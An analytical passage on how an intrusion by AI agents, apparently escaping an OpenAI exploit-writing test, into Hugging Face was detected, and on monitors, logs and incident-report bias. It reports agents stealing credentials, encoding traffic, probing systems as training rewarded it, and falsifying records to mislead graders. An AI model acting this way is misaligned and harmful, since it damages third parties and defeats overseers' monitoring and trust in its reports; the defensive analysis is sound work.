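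Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but not when its first alarm came. The agents first obtained confidential data early on Saturday 11 July, and investigators traced their last action to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their access. If the company noticed on Monday, it did so about 43 to 58 hours after the agents first obtained confidential data. By then, the agents had collected credentials, moved through several internal systems and downloaded private code.

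Accounts of the delay differ. In its first statement, Hugging Face said that connecting the signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises a longer Hugging Face report, says that several security tools produced signals but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. Both accounts could be right if the signals were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

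The number of weak signals also made the attack hard to recognise. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to correlate thousands of such signals across several systems, and that thousands of failed attempts obscured the successful one. An agent that tries everything should be easy to notice when its actions are viewed together, because few legitimate users fail so often and in so many ways. But an operator who reviews the alarms one at a time can easily dismiss each of them. This is a collective anomaly like the password file and the upload in the earlier example, but on a far larger scale.

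The evidence doesn't show how much anomaly scores contributed to the detection. Hugging Face doesn't say which signals its pipeline connected, and some of the tools that noze mentions may have used signatures. The language model that sorted the signals must also have relied on some information about what an attack looks like. The detection is therefore better evidence for combining methods than for using anomaly detection alone.

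### Searching the logs afterwards

Hugging Face learned most of the details from logs. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, some of them from records the agents had left on an outside machine. Language models helped with the reconstruction, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of days.

Searching logs after an incident still depends on knowing what to look for. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had obtained, because the agents had encoded their traffic. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Complete logs therefore preserve evidence that detectors missed at the time, but someone has to suspect an intrusion before searching them.

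Threat detectors also raised false alarms during the investigation. Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial language models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether an attacker or an investigator is asking. The same problem arises when Anthropic's biology classifiers screen vaccine developers' questions. An anomaly detector would probably have done no better, since attack logs are unlike most of what people send to a language model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers.

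### Whether newer monitors would have caught it

OpenAI says that three of its safeguards would have detected the behaviour. The first is the set of classifiers that block dangerous security requests from customers, which would have flagged responses in high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. This is weak evidence because the agents were assigned to write working exploits, and a classifier that flags both assigned and unassigned attacks cannot distinguish a normal test from an escape. OpenAI had also turned these classifiers off because they would have interfered with the test.

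The second is the auto-review mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which another model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI checked. The third is a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

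These claims are plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made them after studying the incident, and it doesn't report how often either safeguard would have flagged harmless runs. OpenAI's earlier monitoring of this kind had concentrated on staff who used coding agents and gave research tests less attention.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI addresses this with a new procedure. If responders cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This would probably have stopped the test in June, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If there were many, staff would probably soon look for reasons to dismiss alerts.

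OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, partly because training had rewarded them. More serious forms of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. An anomaly detector trained on OpenAI's recent runs, with a baseline updated during training, would have treated some of this behaviour as normal.

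OpenAI also found that the misbehaviour was concentrated on tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents were also more likely to join in the misbehaviour when they had more time to reason. An operator could use a lower alarm threshold for long runs on apparently impossible tasks, because misbehaviour would be more common there, which would make a given false positive rate easier to tolerate.

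OpenAI's plans now draw on all three approaches. Its reasoning monitor looks for listed kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, data theft and sabotage. New sensors on its machines look for anomalies in the workload, and tighter network rules limit what agents can contact. It is also adding the kind of bait OWASP recommends. OpenAI wants these controls to be independent, so that an agent must still get past the others if it defeats one.

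### What incident reports leave out

Published incidents include only intrusions that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to what share of intrusions a detector catches. Suppose 100 companies suffer an intrusion. Anomaly detection finds 15, signatures find 5, outsiders report 10, and nobody discovers the remaining 70. Anomaly detection would account for half of the published cases, although it caught only 15 per cent of the intrusions.

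Published delays have the same bias. If half of all intrusions come to light within a week and the rest never do, every published delay will be less than a week. The delay of about two days at Hugging Face may therefore be short compared with delays elsewhere. The delay of months at OpenAI is more informative on this point, because for part of that time staff had some of the evidence and did not understand it.

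The reports also come largely from the companies involved. OpenAI had outside firms check parts of its investigation, but noze notes that nobody outside Hugging Face has independently confirmed its forensic findings. Logs can be incomplete too, particularly if an agent can alter them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or falsify records to mislead the programs that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read, but a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. OWASP advises operators to keep an agent's action records where the agent cannot modify them.

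The most important missing number is the false alarm rate. Hugging Face gives none for its pipeline and doesn't say how many alarms it raised that weekend. OpenAI gives none for its trajectory monitor or for the monitor that it says would have caught the intrusion. Anthropic did publish a refusal rate for its constitutional classifiers, so an operator can estimate how many requests they would block. An operator who wants to copy Hugging Face's approach has no comparable figure for estimating how many reviewers it would need.
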